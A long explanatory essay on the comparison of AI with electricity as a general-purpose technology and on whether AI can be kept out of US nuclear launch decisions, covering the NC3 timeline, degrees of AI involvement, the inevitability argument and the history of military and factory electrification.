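# The comparison of AI with electricity, and whether AI can be kept out of nuclear decisions

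## General-purpose technologies and nuclear command

Military officers, officials and analysts often compare artificial intelligence with electricity. Electricity had only a few uses at first, mainly lighting, but over some decades it spread into nearly every kind of work. On this view, AI will spread in the same way, including through armed forces. Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, said that AI is "like electricity" and will find its way into everything, according to PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*, which cites Wired. Nuclear forces already depend on electricity, from the missile silo to the president's telephone. If AI spreads as far, it may also become part of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

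### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call technologies that spread in this way general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) identified three characteristics of them in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995. Such technologies are used in most sectors of the economy, keep improving long after they first appear, and depend on complementary inventions. Their full benefit arrives only when the industries that adopt them develop new products and methods around them, and often reorganise their work as well. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system, chemical engineering and the internet.

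Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explained in an interview with The Wire China why general-purpose technologies are hard to recognise early. Lighting was the obvious early use of electricity, but the larger productivity gains came much later, from electrified factories. Ding distinguishes invention (the first breakthrough) from innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion (the spread from first use to wide use). When he spoke, the evidence that AI is one of them was still indirect. AI patents are cited by patents from a wider range of fields than biotechnology or blockchain patents are, and a wider range of industries advertises for people with AI skills.

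All three marks concern sectors of the economy. A technology can reach every sector and still not be used for particular tasks within one, so the definition alone cannot settle whether AI will be used for a given decision in a command centre, which depends on how that decision is made.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The US system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 is one part of the nuclear enterprise, which is everything that supports nuclear weapons, including the missiles and bombers, their maintenance, war planning, intelligence and warhead work. The Department of Defense's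 *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions for NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Much of this work goes on every day, even when no launch is expected.

A surprise attack with long-range missiles is the hardest case for the system and shaped its design. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Blair (2019) set out a possible timeline for those 30 minutes in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. The two military commands that matter most in the early minutes are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces.

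| Step | Who acts | Minutes after the Russian launch, in Blair's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | Nobody; the data flow automatically | 1 |
| Analysts assess the data | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence | By 4 |
| Leaders confer | Officers notify the president and reachable advisers; the STRATCOM commander briefs them | 4 to 10 |
| The president decides | The president, with any advisers the president chooses to hear | 10 to 17 |
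| The order goes out | Pentagon officers check the president's identity and transmit the order | 17 to 20 |
| Crews execute | Missile crews check the order, unlock the weapons and fire | 20 to 27 |

Detection is the only step that needs no person. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations process the signal and pass it on. According to the Department of Defense, staff then combine the sensor data with intelligence, check the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites, and assess whether an attack is in progress. For a missile attack on North America, that assessment rests partly on the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes an understanding of the political and military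 situation.

The conference then grows from the bottom up. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander interviewed in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), said that increasingly senior people join as officers try to confirm what is happening. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president at once. The strike options come mostly from the "black book", a set of plans that military planners and lawyers prepare long in advance and keep up to date. STRATCOM can put together a small new option during a crisis, but a strike with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives would take too long to plan.

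Only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. Estimates vary of how long the president would have to decide. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, including updates from the briefers. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, leaves two or three minutes at best, because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the half-hour.

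A president who orders a strike proves their identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes with ones from their own safes. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and they "vote" to launch by turning keys. Two votes are enough, even if the other three crews refuse. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people. Neither kind of missile can be recalled after launch.

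These minutes apply to one scenario. Even then, the president may wait, since submarines would survive a first strike and bombers can take off early. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that nothing requires a launch on warning. The process also need not begin with a warning. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, no incoming missile limits the time for a decision, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officers would use that time to ask questions. An argument for AI that rests on speed is therefore strongest in a surprise attack and much weaker when a president is considering first use.

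### Always and never

The whole chain must meet two demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call "always/never" in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. An article in War on the Rocks credits Feaver with the term.

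Measures that serve one demand tend to weaken the other. The two-vote rule for missile crews serves "always" because it allows a launch even if most of the crews are dead or unwilling, while the codes in the safe serve "never". The United States has shifted the balance over time. Until 1992 the NORAD commander held advance authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons against an attack on US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Until 1997 some submarine crews had the technical ability to launch after losing contact with the leadership. Knight-Boyle attributes the retreat from advance authority to a gradual recognition that its risks outweighed its benefits.

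On the warning side, the main safeguard for "never" is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack. The US system typically uses infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect reflected radio waves. Something that looks like a rocket plume in infrared is unlikely to produce a matching radar track, and a radar fault will not cause a satellite to detect heat.

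This protection has gaps. Ground radars detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes into its flight, when the president may already be on the phone, and as Knight-Boyle points out, a president could order a launch before the radars have reported. The sensors are also independent only until their data are combined. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and set off a false alarm. A realistic tape supplies all the data that the sensors would report in a real attack, so agreement between them would not show that the attack was real, and recognising the mistake required someone who could look outside the data. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, an AI assigned to combine all the sensor information would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack.

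### What "AI" covers

Automation has been part of this chain almost from the start. In the 1950s, the air-defence system SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link early warning to interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. SAGE relied on fixed-rule automation, in which programmers write out the instructions and an engineer can, at least in principle, trace how an input leads to an output. Missile warning is still what Agahi calls semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results.

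A machine learning program derives its rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. During training it adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples, and it then applies those parameters to new data. A classifier for missile warning might take an object's speed, shape and altitude and return the likelihood that the object is a missile. Northrop Grumman was developing software of roughly this kind for the US Space Force in 2024. Engineers can measure how often such a classifier is right on test data, but they generally cannot tell from its parameters why it gave a particular answer. They also have to choose the likelihood at which it raises an alarm. This choice involves the always/never problem, because lowering the threshold misses fewer real launches but gives more false alarms.

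A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, writes and, as an agent, carries out tasks, for example by searching files or running other software. Like a missile classifier, it is built with machine learning, but the classifier returns a score, while a language model's output has no fixed form. It may be an intelligence summary, a war plan or a recommendation to wait, and testers cannot list in advance everything the model might write. The model also picks up biases and gaps from its training text.

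AI is already in nuclear command if fixed-rule automation counts as AI, but the claim needs separate evidence for other kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the best technical case for the comparison with electricity. It argues that machine learning is another way of programming a computer and that computers are everywhere in the nuclear enterprise, so AI could be used wherever there is a computer. But whether a state should or will use it there depends on what that computer does.

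### Four degrees of involvement

The uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise fall into four degrees, according to how close the software comes to the launch decision.

1. AI in support work. The software predicts which missile part is about to fail, works out a cruise missile's route to a target that planners have chosen, or completes a sentence in a staff paper.
2. AI in the information leaders receive. The software sorts sensor data, combines them with intelligence or summarises the result. People judge whether an attack is under way, using material that the software has selected.
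3. AI proposing options. The software drafts, compares or recommends courses of action, and a person chooses.
4. AI deciding. The software's output starts a launch without an authorised leader choosing, at that time, to launch.

Some uses are close to the boundary between categories. Plotting a route to a target is support work, while suggesting which targets to strike is proposing options. Software that only transmits a president's order to the crews is also support work, but if it could issue an order by itself, it would count as AI deciding.

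Hardly anyone objects to AI in support work, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* reports no serious proposal to give a computer the launch decision. The dispute is mostly about using AI to provide information and options, which shapes what the human making the decision knows. In the article's extreme example, a fully automated chain takes in satellite and radar data and delivers a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader is formally a human in the loop but has nothing else to go on, and may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Since 2022, US policy has promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to cover earlier steps in the chain, though how much of the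 assessment of warning data it includes is open to argument.

The four degrees apply to AI inside a state's own nuclear enterprise, but AI in conventional forces can also raise nuclear risk. For example, a military might authorise an AI system to attack satellites that guide an adversary's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary could interpret the attack as a strategic threat, even if no state used AI in its NC3.

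## What people mean when they compare AI to electricity

Latiff made the comparison in July 2025 at the University of Chicago, where dozens of nuclear experts had gathered to teach Nobel laureates about nuclear war (Gault 2025, *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*, Wired). He meant it partly as a warning, and he doubted how meaningful human control would be.

Others at the meeting accepted that AI and nuclear weapons would mix, but were unsure what that meant. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, said AI was influencing the nuclear world as well as daily life. Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, complained nobody really knows what AI is. Herb Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, asked what giving an AI control of a nuclear weapon would mean, and thought language models had come to dominate the debate.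 Lin also brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile alarm to be false.

Gault wrote more about the meeting in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The dozen or so people Gault interviewed said that mixing AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and had probably begun. One of them, Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said some of the known dangers were AI that makes decisions, is open to cyberattack, or invents facts. But Stewart thought that excluding AI entirely would also be a problem, and wanted governments to reduce the risks and keep reassessing them. The laureates' closing declaration asked nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control of nuclear command.

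### From industry to armed forces

The best-known version of the comparison is about business. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, presented AI as "the new electricity" at Stanford's business school. As Lynch (2017) reported, Ng had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform within several years, much as electricity had changed transport, manufacturing, agriculture and health care. Ng was not talking about weapons, and compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought shortages of data and skilled people were slowing AI down.

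Horowitz, a political scientist, applied the comparison to military power in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which sorts technologies by purpose. A missile damages targets and a telegraph carries messages, but electricity has no single purpose and makes many other technologies possible. Horowitz called technologies of this third kind "enabling" and included AI and the internal combustion engine among them. The same image-recognition methods can label holiday photographs or search video from a military drone.

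Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan made the same point as director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2019, he called AI "much more like electricity than a weapon system". That December he told an audience at the U.S. Naval War College that AI was not "a weapons system, a gadget or a widget", according to the college's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*.

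Shanahan made one exception, for nuclear command and control. In the same month as the blog post, Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reported a speech in which Shanahan claimed to be as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone, but would "pause" at this use. Shanahan rejected a recent article's proposal for an American "dead hand", a system that would automatically order a launch if an attack killed the country's leaders. The center also stayed out of the multi-billion-dollar programme to modernise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

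Shanahan gave two reasons for the exception. One was that using nuclear weapons is the ultimate human decision, which would still be true if AI became very reliable. The other was that the technology was immature and needed a lot of testing, a reason that better software would weaken.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on the technology, found no historical parallel that fitted AI and described it as "not even comparable" to electricity (*National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Yet the commission borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" that would reorganise the life of the world. It too expected AI to reach everything, and objected to the comparison only because it considered electricity too modest an example.

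Admiral Richard Correll, who runs US nuclear forces as commander of STRATCOM, expressed the same expectation on 11 August 2026 at a defence intelligence conference in Tampa. He said that the question was not whether AI would be present in future conflict, because it already was. He seems to have meant conflict in general rather than nuclear command, since Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he had just warned that adversaries could use AI for cyber operations, disinformation and targeting. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also includes his next sentence, in which he said the real question was how to shape AI so that it strengthens deterrence and preserves human judgment. He added that AI would not replace people for key decisions.

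The phrasing is common in US military writing. The director's introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) uses similar phrasing about change in general. Writers who use the phrasing treat the presence of AI as settled but leave open what it will be used for.

### Five claims in one comparison

Someone who says AI is like electricity may be making any of five claims, and a listener can accept some and reject others.

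The least disputed meaning is that AI is widely useful. Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale AI, put this most strongly at a congressional hearing. According to Johns, in *Now that everyone uses artificial intelligence*, Wang said that AI could be used in "every single function" and every activity the military has. His claim was about where AI could be used, not whether it would do each job better than the people or software doing it now.

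Horowitz and Shanahan mainly wanted to show that AI is not a single weapon, which affects how people think about controlling it. Shanahan disliked the term "arms control" for AI because the technology is largely commercial, and he preferred international rules and norms. A treaty banning AI itself would be about as impractical as one banning electricity. But a government can restrict one use of a technology without restricting the technology itself. For example, the rule that only the president can order a nuclear launch applies regardless of the equipment involved.

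A much stronger claim, and the natural reading of Latiff's remark, is that nobody can stop AI from spreading. Shanahan came close to this claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), writing that the advantages of AI will lead "inexorably" to wider adoption across national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) expects the integration of machine learning with NC3 to "only grow with time".

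People also use the comparison to say that the effects of AI will come slowly, as Ding and Dafoe do in *Engines of Power* (2021). Shanahan told the Naval War College that adapting the Department of Defense to AI would take generations. But Ng used the same comparison to predict change within several years, so people who make it disagree about the pace. The pace matters for nuclear command because, if AI spreads slowly, governments have time to decide where they want it, even if they cannot stop it spreading.

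Finally, the comparison can mean that users will stop noticing AI, as people rarely think about the current in the wall. This is harmless when software completes a sentence in a staff paper. Shanahan had in mind a more worrying case, in which leaders deciding on nuclear use may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. A president would want to know if a language model had written part of the intelligence summary.

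### The inevitability argument, step by step

The speakers in Chicago gave a conclusion and not a worked-out argument. A full version might look like this:

1. AI is useful in every military function.
2. Armed forces adopt whatever is useful, because otherwise a rival will gain an advantage.
3. So armed forces will use AI in every function.
4. Commanding nuclear forces is a military function.
5. So nuclear-armed states will use AI in commanding nuclear forces.
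6. Deciding whether to launch is part of commanding nuclear forces.
7. So nuclear-armed states will use AI in deciding whether to launch.

Premise 1 is plausible if "useful" means that AI can help somewhere within each function, but it is harder to defend if it means that AI can help with every task. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, pointed out that self-driving cars still have accidents on highways despite abundant data on highway driving, and asked what the training data for nuclear war would be. Nuclear war is the most extreme case of the data shortage Ng describes. Engineers can test a missile detector against real rocket launches, but they have no past nuclear exchanges against which to check a recommendation to retaliate. A modern language model could still produce a plausible recommendation, because it is trained on general text, but nobody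 could measure how often its recommendations would be right.

There is good evidence that armed forces feel the pressure described in premise 2. Shanahan asked the Naval War College audience to imagine that in 15 years China had a fully AI-enabled military and the United States did not, and called the risk of failure unacceptable. Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, including in command and control, would have a "possibly existential" advantage, a belief that would make commanders reluctant to wait.

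Even so, armed forces do not adopt useful technologies automatically or all in the same way. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and they first saw the carrier as a source of spotter planes for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz concludes that the effect of a new technology on world politics depends much more on such choices than on the technology itself. His work is therefore hard to cite in support of the argument that AI is inevitable because it is like electricity.

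Shanahan's exception is a second problem for premise 2. His job was to speed up the adoption of AI, and he thought of it as a kind of electricity, but he still kept it away from nuclear command. More than five years later, Breaking Defense reported that the US military was trying AI on everything from contract documents to global operations, but that nuclear command and control had stayed off-limits. This restraint may not last. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Premise 2 therefore describes a strong tendency, which military leaders have resisted most openly in nuclear command.

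Even if the first five steps hold, the conclusion in step 7 does not follow. A hospital uses electricity in every department, but electricity does not determine who receives a transplant. Similarly, electricity lights the room where a president considers a launch and carries the advisers' voices, but it has no part in the decision.

The gap is easy to miss because US doctrine lists decision-making as one of the five functions of nuclear command, so "AI in every function" seems to include the launch decision by definition. But as Shanahan explains, the doctrine defines this function as assessment, review and consultation on the use of nuclear weapons. AI software that only connected participants to the emergency conference would count as AI in this function even if it gave the president no information, and so would an AI that recommended a strike. The claim that AI is "useful in every function"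 is therefore true even if only the first kind of software is useful, and it does not imply that any state will build the second.

### Whether the functions stay separate

A defender of the argument can reply that these formal boundaries erode in practice. Unlike the electricity that carries an adviser's telephone call, AI can alter the content of what it handles, because it selects, summarises and ranks. If AI is used for everything leading up to the launch decision, it affects that decision, whether or not anyone formally admits it.

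Shanahan makes the most careful case for this view. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or its formal decision procedures, but considered indirect use, through neighbouring systems, "all but certain". For example, the Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to find objects in images, and some US agencies have been trying out language models for general work. Neither is part of nuclear command, but their results may enter an intelligence assessment that nuclear planners may later rely on without knowing where its contents came from.

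An image-recognition system might count too many vehicles at a foreign missile base. A language model could then include the number in a summary, and an analyst under time pressure could repeat it in a report. When a general briefs the president on "unusual activity", nobody in the room may know that the count came from software. The error would have reached a nuclear decision even though no one had put AI into nuclear command.

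The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* also describes AI systems that influence which options seem feasible to commanders by filtering the information they receive. In Hirsh's (2025) Politico article, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, experts say it is getting harder to separate decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation from decisions about conventional weapons. Wolfsthal told Hirsh that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. Without such guidance, the military could more easily bring AI into nuclear decisions by accident.

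With this reply, much of the argument holds. There is a strong case that AI will affect the information leaders receive, and a reasonable case that it will influence their options. The reply does not show that AI will make the decisions. A mistaken vehicle count can pass from one report to another without anyone intending it, but software cannot acquire the power to launch that way. Someone would have to connect it to the system that transmits orders, give it valid codes and remove the people who now check them. Shanahan considers automating launch authority well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe", and worries more about the hidden influences.

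Hidden influences can also be controlled. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In the missile base example, a label disclosing AI's role in the vehicle count would let the briefer ask a person to look at the image again. Such labels would be hard to maintain across hundreds of systems, especially in a crisis, but this practical difficulty does not make the influence inevitable.

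### What "inevitable" could mean

Some people who use the word "inevitable" think something can still be done. In the Japanese broadcaster NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, worries that integrating AI into nuclear weapons is inevitable "in some sense" unless there is very strong pressure against it.

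Preparing for integration is sensible if nothing can stop it, but Holz's condition, that it will happen unless people resist strongly, makes its likelihood a reason to resist. Shanahan also makes a conditional forecast, that without international agreements or norms, states become more likely to put AI directly into NC3. Both forecasts describe what will happen by default, and evidence of competitive pressure supports them better than it supports the claim that integration is inevitable.

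A more basic objection is that "mixing AI and nuclear weapons is inevitable" may be too vague to be false. If "AI" includes the automation that nuclear forces have used for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, the claim predicts nothing. If "mixing" means that a language model advises a president during an attack, the claim is bold and needs its own evidence. Someone can defend the claim using the first meaning while alarming people with the second. Wolfsthal and Lin both identify this problem, Wolfsthal in complaining about the definition of AI and Lin in asking about "control".

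The word "inevitable" adds to the difficulty because it sets no deadline. If a state has not yet given AI some role, someone who believes the claim can always say that it will do so later. A testable forecast would name a use and a date, such as "by 2035 at least one nuclear-armed state will use machine learning to rank strike options for its leader". Experts who agree that the mixing is inevitable might give very different odds for that forecast, and different odds again for a system that launches weapons by itself.

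### The Manhattan Project as a rival image

In the United States, AI is also compared to nuclear weapons, a comparison that can be used to argue for either a race or a treaty. The Department of Energy has called AI "the next Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and promised that the United States would win. Angry Planet also mentions an article by the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wanted the United States and China to regulate AI together, as the world once regulated nuclear weapons.

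Lin objected that the Manhattan Project had a clear end, since everyone could tell it had succeeded when its scientists exploded a nuclear weapon. AI has no comparable test, so Lin told Gault it was unclear what a Manhattan Project for AI would mean. The 2021 commission had made a related point when it denied that the competition in AI was like the race to the moon. Stewart raised another difference. The underlying capacity of nuclear weapons stays much the same even as weapons programmes change, while AI's abilities keep developing after people have started to use it. Rules written for one generation of AI may therefore not suit the next.

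The choice of metaphor can affect policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, examines how they influence governments' approach to the technology. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises one of Maas's examples. When the US military began to speak of "cyberspace", it treated the internet as a domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped to justify creating US Cyber Command.

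The Manhattan Project and electricity suggest different ways AI might enter nuclear command. A Manhattan Project produces a finished device, and leaders can then decide whether to use it. Electricity entered buildings and machines one installation at a time, and most of the people who approved the wiring were not deciding national strategy. Electricity is probably the better guide here, because AI is more likely to get closer to a launch decision through many separate purchases and software updates than through a single choice that a president or legislature could debate.

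## How electricity spread through armed forces, and how AI is spreading

If AI is entering armed forces the way electricity did, the history of military electrification should help predict how fast and how far AI will spread. Few scholars have studied that history. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe, then at the AI company DeepMind, developed a theory of how general-purpose technologies change armed forces and tested it on the period from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

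### Ding and Dafoe's theory

Ding and Dafoe trace how a technology spreads through the branches and divisions of a military, much as economists trace its spread from industry to industry. They expected broad effects from many modest improvements across the force, not from one decisive weapon. They also expected a delay of decades, because each unit needs new skills and equipment and often has to reorganise. Much of the benefit would come indirectly, from civilian factories that become more productive and can then make more and better weapons.

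The theory also predicts that the countries that gain most will be those whose civilian economies can support the new technology. Any army can buy a dynamo (an electric generator), but to electrify itself it needs electricians, parts suppliers and power stations, most of which belong to the civilian economy. Ding and Dafoe therefore disagreed with Horowitz and another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, who had suggested that technologies driven by private companies could spread quickly to weaker militaries and narrow the gap with stronger ones. Their argument is the military version of Ding's diffusion theory, in which a country benefits from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, which requires a large base of ordinary engineers more than a few star researchers.

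### Electricity in armies and navies

Many people expected electricity to produce terrible weapons. The inventor of the Gatling gun said in 1891 that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world, and in 1911 an American magazine published a vision of 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores without warning. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and firing guns. On the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, electrical range finders and communications let officers control the heavy guns centrally, which made long-range fire practical. Communications also became targets. Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships in 1904, and in the First World War the British used radio intelligence against German submarines and broke German diplomatic codes.

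Ding and Dafoe think that today's focus on autonomous weapons may be as misplaced as the old predictions of electric rays. They expect AI to matter more in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics. Most of these functions help inform a leader before a launch decision. If Ding and Dafoe are right, some of AI's largest military effects will be close to nuclear decisions, where its role is disputed.

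The dynamo dates from 1866 and the transformer from 1886, but even the first militaries to adopt key electrical innovations made them standard only shortly before the First World War. Slower ones did so between the wars or after the Second World War. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Before radio, a captain out of sight of land made decisions alone, but with radio his superiors could give him orders at sea. Of the examples in the study, this is the closest electricity came to changing who makes decisions.

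Armed forces also depended on civilian industry. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian electrician with similar skills earned about $100. Until 1898 the US military preferred direct current, even as commercial companies moved to alternating current. Running separate systems for military posts became expensive, and the military eventually adopted the civilian standard for its coastal defences.

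To test the claim about industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, and as early as the Crimean War it had damaged two British ships with electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army had so little signalling equipment and so little skill in encryption that the Germans knew its marching orders in detail, and they captured about 100,000 men.

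Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, a much narrower technology from the same years, to check whether poverty or a badly run military could explain Russia's lag in adopting electricity. Russia stayed closer to Britain in submarines. Its navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad, and in 1912 Russia launched the world's first submarine minelayer.

This comparison weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out. Poverty alone might produce the same pattern, because a poor country can concentrate its money and best engineers on 18 boats more easily than on a technology that every regiment needs. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied only one general-purpose technology and that AI differs from it, for example in its autonomy. Counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they conclude that AI's slow early phase could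 last until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timeline.

The study is also limited as evidence about nuclear command, because Ding and Dafoe traced where armed forces used electricity and did not look for tasks from which commanders kept it out. Their evidence helps predict how quickly AI will spread through armed forces in general, but hardly helps show whether a state can keep AI out of one decision.

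### Why factories took so long

The delay is easier to explain from factory records than from military ones. The economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed out that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Farsighted engineers already knew what electricity could do for factories and homes, but each share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

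The reason was how factories distributed power. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside it. The shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and if it broke, work stopped in the whole room or factory.

The first owners to electrify kept all of this and changed only the engine, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Owners then adopted group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Unit drive later gave each machine its own motor, so owners could remove the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order materials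 moved through the plant, build lighter single-storey factories, and alter one department without stopping the others.

According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factory owners had good reason to wait because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, investment picked up in the 1920s, and firms built new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

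David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not, and links delays in electrifying to power transmission and finance. Some owners probably waited because they lacked a power line or a loan, rather than because electricity had little to offer them.

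In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) later applied the same reasoning to computers and argued that such changes also require new regulations and habits of mind.

### The logistic curve

The logistic curve is a common way to describe the spread of a technology. It is S-shaped: adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off when few people are left to adopt. If s is the share that has adopted by year t, then

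s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches one half and k sets the speed. The equation can also take the form

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − m)

The left-hand side rises by the same amount, k, every year, so two observations are enough to draw the whole curve.

According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), electric motors accounted for 4.8 per cent of the horsepower driving machines in American factories in 1899 and 53.1 per cent in 1919. The left-hand side of the equation therefore rose from −2.98 to 0.12, or about 3.1 in 20 years, which makes k about 0.155. Going from 10 to 90 per cent requires a rise from −2.20 to 2.20, or about 4.4, which would take roughly 28 years at that rate.

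| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Curve drawn through 1899 and 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 19% |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 84% |
| 1939 | 86.1% | 96% |

The curve is too high in the later years. Motors had not reached 90 per cent by 1939, so the actual rise from 10 to 90 per cent took more than 30 years.

A bigger problem with using such a curve to forecast AI in nuclear command is that the formula has the share eventually approach 100 per cent, but whether that will happen is in dispute. A forecaster can replace the 1 at the top of the fraction with a lower ceiling, for a technology that some users will never adopt. However, curves with high and low ceilings look almost the same in the early years, so rapid early adoption is weak evidence that AI will be adopted for the last few tasks.

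### AI in the Pentagon in 2026

GenAI.mil is a portal that gives US service members, civilian defence staff and contractors access to commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, and it had more than one million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By May 2026, the Pentagon counted about 1.5 million AI users (Smith, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, 2026).

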